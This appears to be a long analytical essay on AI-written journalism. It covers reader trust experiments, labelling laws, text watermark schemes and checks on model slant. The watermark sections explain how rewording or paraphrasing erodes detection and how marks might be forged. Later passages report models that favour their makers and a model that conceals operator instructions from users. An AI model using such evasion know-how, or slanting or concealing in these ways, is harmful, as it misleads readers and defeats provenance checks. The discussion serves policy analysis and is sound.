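Experiments with labels suggest that readers in general trust a news outlet less when told that it uses AI. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, had 1,483 Americans read an AI-generated article about the film "Barbie", a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the American president's son. All the articles carried the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Readers who saw a label explaining that the outlet had used AI rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label. But both groups thought the article itself was about equally accurate and fair.

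The drop in trust occurred mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. People who distrusted the news rated the outlet the same with or without the label, perhaps because they had little trust left to lose. Newspapers that label honestly therefore lose trust among the readers most inclined to believe them. The drop nearly disappeared when the article ended with a list of its sources. Although the label lowered trust in the outlet, more than 80% of participants said that news organisations should tell readers when they use AI.

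The effect may be different for a real newspaper, since readers had only the label and the name to judge by. The name may also have made some of them think of AI. Among those who commented without having seen a label, 19% mentioned AI.

An earlier study found a larger drop. Luca Cian, writing for the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people that he and three colleagues published in 2022. Labelling a story as AI-generated reduced trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points. Like the 20% discount in the example, the label reduced trust in true and false stories alike.

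Cian believes that the loss of trust stays the same however a newspaper words its disclosure. The effect of Toff and Simon's source list counts against this, and so does a small experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026). The 40 participants trusted articles less when a detailed notice explained how AI had been used, but not when the notice was a single line. Both notices made them check sources more often, especially the detailed one. Checking is a better response than trusting all labelled articles less, because it can separate sound articles from unsound ones.

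People judge AI news more harshly in surveys than when they read it. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) cite a Swiss survey in which 29% of people would read news generated entirely by AI, 55% would read news written with its help and 84% would read news made without it. In their own experiment, they gave 599 German-speaking Swiss adults excerpts of political news that were written by journalists, rewritten by ChatGPT or generated by ChatGPT. Before learning who had written the excerpts, people rated all three kinds about equally for credibility, readability and expertise. After learning this, those who had read the AI versions were more willing to continue reading than those who had read the journalists' text. Gilardi and colleagues suspect that curiosity explains this difference. People's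 willingness to read AI news in future was the same in every group.

Outside experiments, trust in news is falling. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of them trust the news, the lowest share since the series began in 2015, and that trust fell in 29 markets. The survey can't show how much of the fall is due to AI, and politics or the economy could account for it.

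The survey also suggests that people who use a source trust it more than people who don't. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of respondents trust chatbots' answers, while The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the figure at 44% among those who use chatbots for news. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, which means few of these readers can know whether the answers deserve their trust.

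### Distrust that sends readers to a newspaper

Lower trust doesn't always drive readers away. Campante, Durante and colleagues ran an experiment in early 2025 with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). About 17,200 readers, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which were AI-generated. The other saw similar pictures and had to identify where they had been taken. The first group got 28% of the answers right and the second got 88%, so most readers in the first group learned that they couldn't tell which pictures were AI-generated.

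Those who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, and their trust in the media fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Their trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung also fell. But over the next three days they visited its website 2.5% more often than the comparison group. Five months later, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the comparison group.

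Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and every source makes errors. AI makes all sources less accurate, but it has a smaller effect on a newspaper that checks its material. Suppose the variance of a newspaper's errors rises from 1 to 2, while that of a social media feed rises from 3 to 7. The newspaper is now less reliable, so readers are right to trust it less. But a reader who combines the two sources in the best proportions should raise the newspaper's weight from 75% to 78%, because the feed has deteriorated more.

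The experiment shows that readers don't simply give up on news once they learn that they can't spot fakes. It is less clear how far this extends beyond the newspaper's loyal readers, because the quiz increased visits among heavy readers but had no effect on light ones. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 no longer found the extra worry about misinformation. The quiz was also about pictures rather than writing. A newspaper can promise to check where a photograph came from, but readers would find it harder to judge a promise that no article leaves out anything important.

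### Reputation in place of style

If readers can no longer judge an article by its style, they can still go by the name at the top of the page. Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar shift after the site introduced a tool in April 2023 that wrote tailored letters for applicants. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and the site's reputation score, which summarises an applicant's past work, rose by 22%. Experienced employers reduced their reliance on the letters more than new ones did.

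Cui and colleagues note that this shift towards reputation may favour established workers over newcomers, because a reputation takes time to earn. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for cover letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other facts employers could see accounted for only about 3% of the differences in applicants' ability. In their simulation of a market where letters carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

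Readers can probably learn more from a newspaper's name than from a score on a freelancing site, because a newspaper publishes thousands of articles and has editors who answer for them. New writers have no such record. An editor who used to accept unknown contributors because of a well-written pitch now has less evidence to judge them by, particularly after cases like that of the invented freelancer Margaux Blanchard. The safe choice is a writer the editor already knows, and new writers can't build a record without being published.

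The newspaper audit found AI text far more often in small papers than in large ones. A local paper's own readers may know the reporter personally, but outsiders know only that the paper is small. Readers who discount local news because of the audit's finding will also discount the local papers that use no AI.

Writers who use a pseudonym can earn a reputation under it, and some, such as an employee of the quarry who knows about the wells, have good reasons to hide their real names. But they can easily abandon a pseudonym, so the threat of punishment deters them less. If models can also fill a new account with years' worth of plausible articles in an afternoon, readers will have to look at when the articles appeared and whether anyone has checked them.

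Reputation also protects readers better from errors than from slant. A newspaper that invents a quotation may lose readers' trust when the person quoted complains, but readers can't blame it for an omission they don't notice. A trusted name can therefore keep readers from suspecting covert slant, and the more they rely on names, the more an interested party gains by getting its copy into a trusted newspaper.

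### Suspicion of human writers

Readers who can't tell the difference can also mistake a person's work for a machine's. The best available evidence on how this affects trust concerns pictures. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or an AI-generated copy of the scene, with or without a credit or label.

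Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% said afterwards that it was AI-generated. A credit naming the agency and the photographer lowered this only to 43%. Of those who saw the AI picture without a label, 46% said it was AI-generated, so people were more or less guessing. Which picture people saw made no clear difference to how many asked for the website's newsletter. But people who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. They also thought less of the website.

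Adena and colleagues assigned the pictures at random but could not assign participants' beliefs about them, and they asked about the picture only after participants had decided on the newsletter. Some participants may have disliked the website first and suspected the picture as a result. Still, suspicion can spread from one part of an article to the rest. One participant saw the label under the AI picture and concluded that AI had also written the article.

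The same thing probably happens with text, and most of the suspicion would fall on articles written by people. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, the four freelancers who rarely used chatbots suspected slightly more than half of the articles of being AI-written, whether or not they were. If readers like them judged 1,000 newspaper articles, 90 of them AI-written, they would suspect about 51 of the AI-written articles and 473 of the 910 written by people, so nine out of ten of their suspicions would be wrong. Even for readers as good as the five frequent users, up to about a third could be wrong.

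Most readers don't ask who wrote each article in a newspaper. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. Readers are therefore likely to suspect writers whom somebody has singled out, for instance by posting a detector's score. A well-known columnist can survive such suspicion more easily than a newcomer, whose readers have no earlier work to compare.

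Honest writers can lose credit for their work even when nobody accuses them of using AI. Cui and colleagues found that tailored letters lost their value whether or not applicants used the site's tool to write them. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, but applicants who had done the work themselves could no longer show it. A journalist who spends an afternoon writing a clear explanation of groundwater may likewise get no more credit than someone who generated one with AI.

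False suspicion also helps people who want to avoid blame. Harris, drawing on Rini, observes that liars risk less when they can dismiss the evidence as fake. If a local reporter reveals that the quarry would lower the water in 80 wells, the company can reply that a chatbot wrote the story. The reporter can produce drafts and notes to disprove this, but by then the town may be arguing about the reporter instead of the wells.

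## Watermarks, labels and disclosure laws

Watermarks are meant to show who chose the words in a text without anyone having to judge its style, which would help a reporter whose story a quarry company dismisses as a chatbot's work. A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI company puts into its model's word choices, and only someone with a secret key can check for it. The pattern doesn't depend on em dashes or neat endings, so it remains when the prose improves. The European Union now requires AI companies to mark their models' text, and it requires some publishers to tell readers when a text is AI-written. Both measures reveal that AI wrote the text, so their value against covert influence depends on what readers do once they know.

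### A watermark made of two groups of words

The simplest text watermark divides the vocabulary in two. Adobe Experience League, a site run by the software company Adobe, credits this scheme to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who published it in 2023. It works like this:

1. Before the model writes each word, a program combines the secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The sorting looks random and changes from word to word.
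2. The program slightly raises the probabilities of the favoured words, and the model draws its next word as usual.
3. To check a text later, someone with the key repeats the sorting at every word and counts how many words fall in the favoured half.

When many words would do, the favoured half starts with about 50% of the probability. If the program multiplies that weight by 1.5, the share rises to 60% (0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5)). A person who has never seen the key will use favoured words about half the time, by chance. The checker therefore asks how far the count k in a text of n words is from n/2, measured in standard deviations:

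z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

| Length of text | Favoured words expected by chance | Favoured words at 60% | z | Chance of so many without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | about 1 in 10 |
| 500 words | 250 | 300 | 4.5 | about 1 in 200,000 |

Both rows have the same share of favoured words, but only the longer text gives strong evidence of a watermark. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* gives an eight-word example in which seven words match the key in marked text and four match in ordinary text. Someone writing without a model would match at least seven out of eight about one time in 28, so a single marked sentence is weak evidence.

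One advantage of watermarks over detectors such as Pangram is that people who happen to write like chatbots run no extra risk of a false accusation. Unmarked text matches the watermark only by chance, as in a series of coin tosses, and the odds are the same whoever wrote it, as long as the checker counts repeated phrases only once. Watermarks also avoid the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for detectors that see only the text. Someone with the key can recognise marked text even if it is written exactly in the style of a journalist.

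### How Claude's watermark differs

Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, described the watermark in Anthropic's Claude models as a two-group scheme. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works*, published a day later on 14 August 2026, describes a different method. According to Anthropic, Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, and this version changes only the source of the randomness the model uses to pick words.

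Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are still effectively random, so nobody's chances change. But someone who knew where in pi the players had started could later tell from the full list of moves that they hadn't used a die.

In the published SynthID-Text method, the program draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities and chooses among them in a tournament. In one simplified round, it draws two candidates. It uses the key and the last few words to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, then picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. The full method repeats this over several rounds with new scores.

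Suppose a model without a watermark would continue a sentence about the weather with "grey" 80% of the time and "overcast" the other 20%. The table shows how often each method would produce "grey", depending on which word the key favors.

| The key prefers | How often | Two groups | One round of SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | a quarter of the time | 85.7% | 96% |
| "overcast" | a quarter of the time | 72.7% | 64% |
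| neither | half the time | 80% | 80% |
| Average | | 79.6% | 80% |

The two-group scheme makes the rarer word slightly more common in the long run. SynthID-Text leaves each word's average frequency unchanged, even though it follows the key more strongly at each step and so leaves a clearer pattern. OpenAI's method, textGrain, also preserves these averages. OpenAI explains that the key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from that set. OpenAI wanted more control over the balance between making the mark easy to detect and varying the answers to the same prompt.

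Readers don't seem to notice the watermark. Google DeepMind put it on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. But because news readers can't see a watermark, it can't replace the stylistic signs they might use to recognize AI writing. Someone with the key has to check the text and tell them.

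### What weakens the mark

According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a watermark "can only hide in freedom the model already has". After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice. News reports contain many names, figures and quotations that leave the model equally little choice. If half the words in a 500-word report were fixed like this, the share of favoured words in the two-group example would fall from 60% to 55%, and z from 4.5 to 2.2. The report would have to be 2,000 words long to bring z back to 4.5.

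OpenAI's tests show the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company's checker recognised about 80% of marked psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens. The rates for mathematics were much lower. Detection rates also vary by language. Before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages with weaker detection, a test of all 24 official EU languages found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish texts but only 42.2% of Romanian ones.

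Changing one word also spoils the watermark evidence from the words after it, because the sorting at each word depends on the words before it. If the key uses the four preceding words, a word still gives evidence only when it and those four are all unchanged. If an editor replaces a quarter of all words at random, that happens 24% of the time (0.75⁵), and z in the 500-word example would fall from 4.5 to about 1.1. If the editor changed only one word in twenty, z would still be about 3.5. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed.

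Anthropic similarly expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. An editor could unintentionally remove most of the first model's watermark by asking a second model to put a draft into the newspaper's house style. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that a watermark could survive paraphrasing, but a checker might then need much more text to detect it.

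Stan criticised Claude's watermark for marking text that the model had only proofread, which EU law exempts from marking. Anthropic's explanation suggests that this will rarely matter. If Claude corrects a few commas in a reporter's article, nearly all the words are still the reporter's, and the corrections are probably too few to detect. But the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. For instance, it would not have shown how much of the Dartmouth provost's column was original thinking.

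A check with Anthropic's key also can't detect text from another company's model, confirm that a person wrote a text, or identify the user.

An editor's trust in a positive result should depend on the threshold. OpenAI's published rates allow 1% false positives. In the earlier example with that rate, only 40% of flags were correct at a newspaper that seldom uses AI. A stricter threshold would solve this but miss more marked articles. An editor who checked each article for five companies' marks, with a 1% false positive rate for each, would wrongly flag almost 5% of unmarked articles.

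### Who marks text and who can check it

Anthropic now marks text from 19 models, including several released before the law took effect, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The mark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a developer changes settings such as the temperature. That fits how watermarks work, because the key influences which word a model chooses and can't do so if the model always takes the most probable one.

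Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models through its API can turn the mark on anywhere, but it is off by default. Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's, worldwide | Approved organisations, including news media and fact-checkers |
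| OpenAI | ChatGPT's in the EU; API text if the customer turns the mark on | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Google | Gemini's | No public checker for text as of October 2026 |

The entry on Google's checker comes from the British marketing agency Opace. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer public tools for checking files, but neither tool reads text watermarks. Most people therefore still have no way to test an article, as Stellman (2026) observes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

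One reason for this caution, which OpenAI cites, is the risk of misses and false positives. A public checker would also help people hide their use of AI, because they could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. Someone who learned enough about the pattern could also forge it, for example to make a reporter's own article look like Claude's work. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists resistance to forgery among the things a good mark needs. It also discusses whether a single check could cover every company's models, and describes existing techniques as promising.

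American newspapers can check for watermarks in only some AI writing. An approved editor can check a guest column for Claude's mark. If the columnist used ChatGPT, the column probably has no mark, and the editor couldn't use OpenAI's checker to look for one. A public relations firm that trains an OpenAI model on a columnist's archive, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with novelists' work, could leave the watermark off. So could anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer, because they control the program that chooses the words.

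Watermarks are therefore best at detecting AI use by people who aren't trying to hide it. That includes many of the journalists and contributors in the newspaper audit, so watermarks could make estimates of AI use more accurate. But they would reveal little about a campaign whose organisers choose their model to avoid watermarks.

Watermarks could also appear in articles by reporters who used no AI. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns press offices that using Claude to clean up or translate a release could watermark it. A local paper that printed a long passage from such a release would also print the watermark, which would be useful because it might lead an editor to ask where the passage came from.

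### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and companies had until 2 December to make older AI systems comply. The law divides responsibility between providers, which build and supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them to produce and publish content (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). In the quarry dispute, the AI company is a provider, and the newspaper that drafts its reports with a chatbot is a deployer.

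Providers must make sure that software can recognise their systems' output as artificial, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

Deployers must disclose that a text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, meaning that they answer for it in law or under professional rules. Companies that break either set of rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

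A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with help from the Commission's AI Office, explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign. According to the European Commission, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. The Code doesn't require watermarks in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, so a short AI-written news brief can go without one. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarks lower writing quality only in very short texts (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

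By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part on marking, but xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the European Commission's list. A few news sites had signed the labelling part, such as Delfi and 15min in Lithuania and Dimokratia in Greece, but most of its signatories were other kinds of business. Newspapers have little reason to sign if they expect to qualify for the exemption.

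### For and against the editorial exemption

Under these rules, a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written report on the quarry hearing without a label if an editor reviews it and the publisher takes responsibility. A website that automatically publishes the same report must label it. Stan objects that the label is almost never required, since AI-written novels and marketing copy don't need one either.

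One argument for the exemption is that readers gain more from having someone accountable for a report than from knowing how it was drafted. Readers who think a report is wrong can complain to the editor or sue the publisher, whether a reporter or a model wrote it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to have someone read their AI copy. Mandatory labels might hurt honest newspapers, since a label lowered trust in the outlet in Toff and Simon's experiment.

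Labels would also be hard to apply sensibly. If a model suggested a headline, shortened two paragraphs and translated a quotation, should the article carry the same label as one written entirely by a model? If a newspaper labelled every article a model had helped with, most of its articles would soon carry labels, and readers would learn to ignore them.

The main argument against the exemption is that a publisher can accept responsibility without reviewing carefully. The Chicago Sun-Times had editors when it published its supplement with invented experts, and so did Dawn when it printed the chatbot's offer of a "snappier" version. The faulty AI-generated articles that Russell and colleagues found had all appeared in newspapers, so whatever review they received did not catch the errors. A European-style exemption would presumably have covered most of these articles.

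Review catches mistakes in what a report includes, but even a careful editor may miss a slant created by an omission, such as the missing hydrologist in version 1 of the hearing report. The exemption treats review as a substitute for disclosure, even though disclosure might lead some readers to wonder what was left out.

The law also requires labels from the publishers least likely to add them. Respectable newspapers usually qualify for the exemption, while anonymous propaganda sites have to label their articles. DC Weekly, the Russian site that posed as an American newspaper, would probably have ignored the requirement.

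The exemption seems defensible for newspapers that really do review their copy, especially as a label would not identify a hidden sponsor. But readers can't tell which newspapers do this review. A publisher could reduce the problem by recording who reviewed each AI-written article and what they checked, and showing the record to anyone with a serious complaint.

### Laws in New York and China

A proposed New York law, the NY FAIR News Act, would be stricter with newspapers than the European law, under which review can replace a label. The version its sponsors announced in February 2026 would have required news organisations both to label anything that generative AI had substantially written and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. It would also have made them tell their staff how they use AI.

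California's AI Transparency Act, by contrast, covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does nothing about AI-written news.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to text as well as pictures and sound. They require a visible label and another in the file's metadata, the hidden information that accompanies it. Platforms must check users' posts for the metadata label. If a platform doesn't find one but detects other traces of AI, it must tell readers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. Users can ask an AI company for text without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

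China therefore makes platforms responsible for labelling that Europe leaves mostly to publishers. This would help readers who find articles on social media, provided the platform correctly identifies AI writing. However, a label in a file's metadata is easily lost because, unlike a watermark, it isn't copied with the text. The records could help investigators find out who requested a text, but they also give the authorities a list of people who use AI to write, which might deter anonymous critics of the government.

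### Newspaper and platform policies

Outside these laws, readers depend on what publishers choose to tell them. Newspapers disagree about who may use AI. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, for example, have different rules for guest columns. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat any generative AI output as unvetted source material.

Most of these policies depend on trust. The Washington Post, for instance, has to either take its guest writers' word that they didn't use AI or rely on a detector. Watermarks could help a little. News media can apply for access to Claude's checker, so an editor could test a column before publication without accusing anyone on the basis of style. A missing mark wouldn't prove that the writer hadn't used AI, and a mark might come from heavy AI editing, so the editor would still have to ask the writer how the column was written.

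A policy that forbids AI can also discourage honesty, because authors have a reason to keep quiet if admitting to using a chatbot means their column will be rejected. The Financial Times added a note to Ricardo Hausmann's column telling readers how he had written it, but other contributors may have concluded that they should avoid a similar note.

Some platforms let readers do the checking instead. Substack's Pangram scans, for example, don't depend on the writer's honesty or on cooperation from AI companies. LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting posts that seem "like AI slop". Pangram at least has a measured error rate, whereas the button relies on ordinary readers, who did little better than chance at spotting AI writing in experiments and might press it because they dislike a post's opinion.

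### Whether knowing about the machine protects readers

All these measures, and the fourth premise of the worry, are based on the assumption that readers benefit from knowing that a text is AI-written. If readers use stylistic signs to protect themselves against hidden goals, a clear label should protect them even better.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy proposal, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average the messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved.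 The labels also did not clearly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the three groups were equal in size and the shifts in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.4 points, or a third of the total effect. The label also called the AI an expert, which may have reassured people. A label might have more effect if it were plainer, or if people already had firm opinions on the subject. Still, the result fits Toff and Simon's finding that a label barely changed how people judged the article itself.

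It also fits the evidence that AI persuades mainly through information, because a fact about the quarry is still true if a chatbot wrote it.

The experiment undermines the fourth premise. If an explicit label that people believe barely reduces persuasion, stylistic signs such as frequent em dashes are unlikely to have reduced it much. Readers would then lose little protection against hidden goals when models stop writing in a recognizable style. Labels may have other benefits. In Prajod's small experiment, they led people to check sources more often, which could reveal an omission.

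*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as rated by 500 separate judges, and their own opinions had also shifted in a survey afterwards. Unlike readers of an unlabelled article, they knew that a machine was suggesting the words.

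Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) extended this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants again shifted their attitudes towards the assistant's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning some participants that the assistant was biased, either before or after they used it, did not reduce the effect.

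This warning went further than an AI label because it was about the slant itself. Participants read that they should be careful, but they didn't see which arguments the assistant had left out, and they still had to write with its suggestions in front of them. A warning that included the missing arguments might work better. The experiments also took place in surveys, where people had little reason to defend their first opinion, so a reporter who knows the quarry dispute well might resist the suggestions more.

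The same suggestions influenced people less when they read them as fixed text than when the assistant offered them during writing. A slanted model may therefore affect the journalist who drafts with it more than it affects the newspaper's readers. This is a problem for the European exemption, which relies on human review. A reporter who drafts a story with a model and then reviews it may already share the model's slant and not notice what the story leaves out. A colleague who hasn't used the model and has read the minutes of the hearing would be a better reviewer.

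## Checking whose goals the news serves

Someone with the minutes of a quarry hearing can see that a news report leaves out a hydrologist who spoke there, whether a reporter or an AI model wrote it. Other safeguards also work even when nobody knows who wrote the report, but each requires readers to trust somebody.

### What publishers can disclose

The oldest safeguard is a named editor who answers for what the newspaper prints and corrects its mistakes. This works well against false statements, because people who are misquoted tend to complain. Version 1 of the hearing report has no errors to correct, but it omits the hydrologist's warning. An editor could add the warning to the online version only if somebody noticed the omission and the editor was willing to act against the newspaper's interests.

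Readers can discount an owner's goals more easily if they know who the owner is. Article 6 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law, requires media companies to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. *Media service provider reporting obligations*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, adds that they must report how much they earn each year from state advertising and from public bodies outside the EU. Each EU country must collect this information in a database. According to MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers*, these requirements are meant to reveal who owns, controls and stands behind the media.

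A resident could find out if the quarry's director owned the town's newspaper through a holding company. But the advertising figures cover only public bodies, so they would not show what the quarry company spends on advertisements. They would also leave out what the company pays a resident to sign a column, because that money never passes through the newspaper. Guo (2025), in a Stanford Law School working paper, objects that many of Article 6's strongest measures are not binding.

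Publishers and regulators disagree about who should keep records of media ownership. The Act lets each country choose the authority, as CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, points out. Coimisiún na Meán's *Media ownership databases* describes two databases that the Irish regulator already runs with Dublin City University, and a planned law that would require companies to report changes. In ENPA's *Joint letters*, newspaper publishers call state press registries disproportionate because the Act already requires media outlets to disclose their owners. They have a point, because a hostile government could use a registry to harass its critics. But self-disclosure relies on the honesty of owners whom readers may have reason to doubt.

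The Journalism Trust Initiative runs an international standard that more than 2,600 news organisations in 135 countries use to assess their own practices. Over 900 have published the resulting reports. Some then pay for or otherwise arrange an audit by an independent firm, which issues a certificate if they meet every requirement. Far fewer organisations earn a certificate than publish a report. In a 2025 count for Ukraine, more than 100 organisations took part, 67 had published reports and 12 had certificates.

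One of those Ukrainian companies, Status Quo, told the Journalism Trust Initiative that the audit made it write down rules it had understood only intuitively, including rules for dealing with its founders and the authorities. An audit like this could expose a newspaper that has no barrier between its owner and its reporters, but it would probably miss an owner who ignores the barrier and telephones the editor. Donors also use certificates to decide whom to fund, which gives dishonest publishers a reason to want one. CIMA (2023), an American centre that supports independent media abroad, observes that such schemes work only if readers, platforms, advertisers and newspapers all trust them.

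### Rules for the models

AI companies publish rules about slant too. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) forbade a model to steer users towards its own agenda, and counted "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. By default, the model also had to give the strongest arguments for each position.

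OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity is still the default. Users and developers can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses they would like it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the product's users.

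This order leaves a large gap for news. In an example from the 2025 version, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it should say no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, though its usage policies ban some kinds of intentional deception. A newspaper that drafts articles with the model is in the same position as that business. Its owner could tell the model to open every report with jobs without breaking the rule on objectivity, and readers would see only the finished article. Anthropic also lets business customers set up Claude to reflect their own views, within its usage policy.

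OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that if its models decided which instructions were good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a vast scale. This defence is reasonable, because newspapers are entitled to an editorial line, and an AI company that overruled them would impose its own goals on all of them at once.

Published rules are most useful as a standard to hold the companies to. Anthropic's rules are in a constitution, a long document it uses to train Claude. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, according to a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic says that publishing the document lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. If Claude kept leaving the wells out of its summaries, Anthropic could hardly claim that this was intended. Anthropic and OpenAI both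 admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its document.

A commentary in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* finds that the constitution avoids a hard question about two things Anthropic wants from Claude, loyalty to the company and support for public trust in information. These could conflict when a researcher is investigating Anthropic or a user is comparing Claude with its competitors. *Corporate Loyalty* found that models protected their makers in news about AI companies.

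Companies can disclose hidden instructions as well as general rules. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude chatbot, and xAI does the same for Grok. Readers of such a prompt would spot an order like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa, but not a slant that came from training. Newspapers could publish the instructions they give their drafting tools, but even an honest newspaper might not know every instruction the tools receive. OpenAI, for example, warns that businesses may be unaware of messages it adds. Readers would also have to trust that the published instructions are the ones in use. An auditor could check this by running the tool with those instructions on the press releases and minutes the newspaper used, then comparing the results with what it printed.

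### Testing a model for even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) described a test that gives a model pairs of requests. For the quarry, a pair might be "Argue that the quarry should open" and "Argue that it should not". A second model, the grader, judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for the quarry and a few bullet points against it would fail. The grader separately records whether each answer acknowledges the other side and whether the tested model refused to help.

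Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such instructions can make a substantial difference. GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Gemini still scored highest, so the instructions can't explain the whole ranking. But they make the scores a poor guide for newspapers, because a newspaper that builds its own tool on Claude writes its own instructions, and nobody has tested the model with those.

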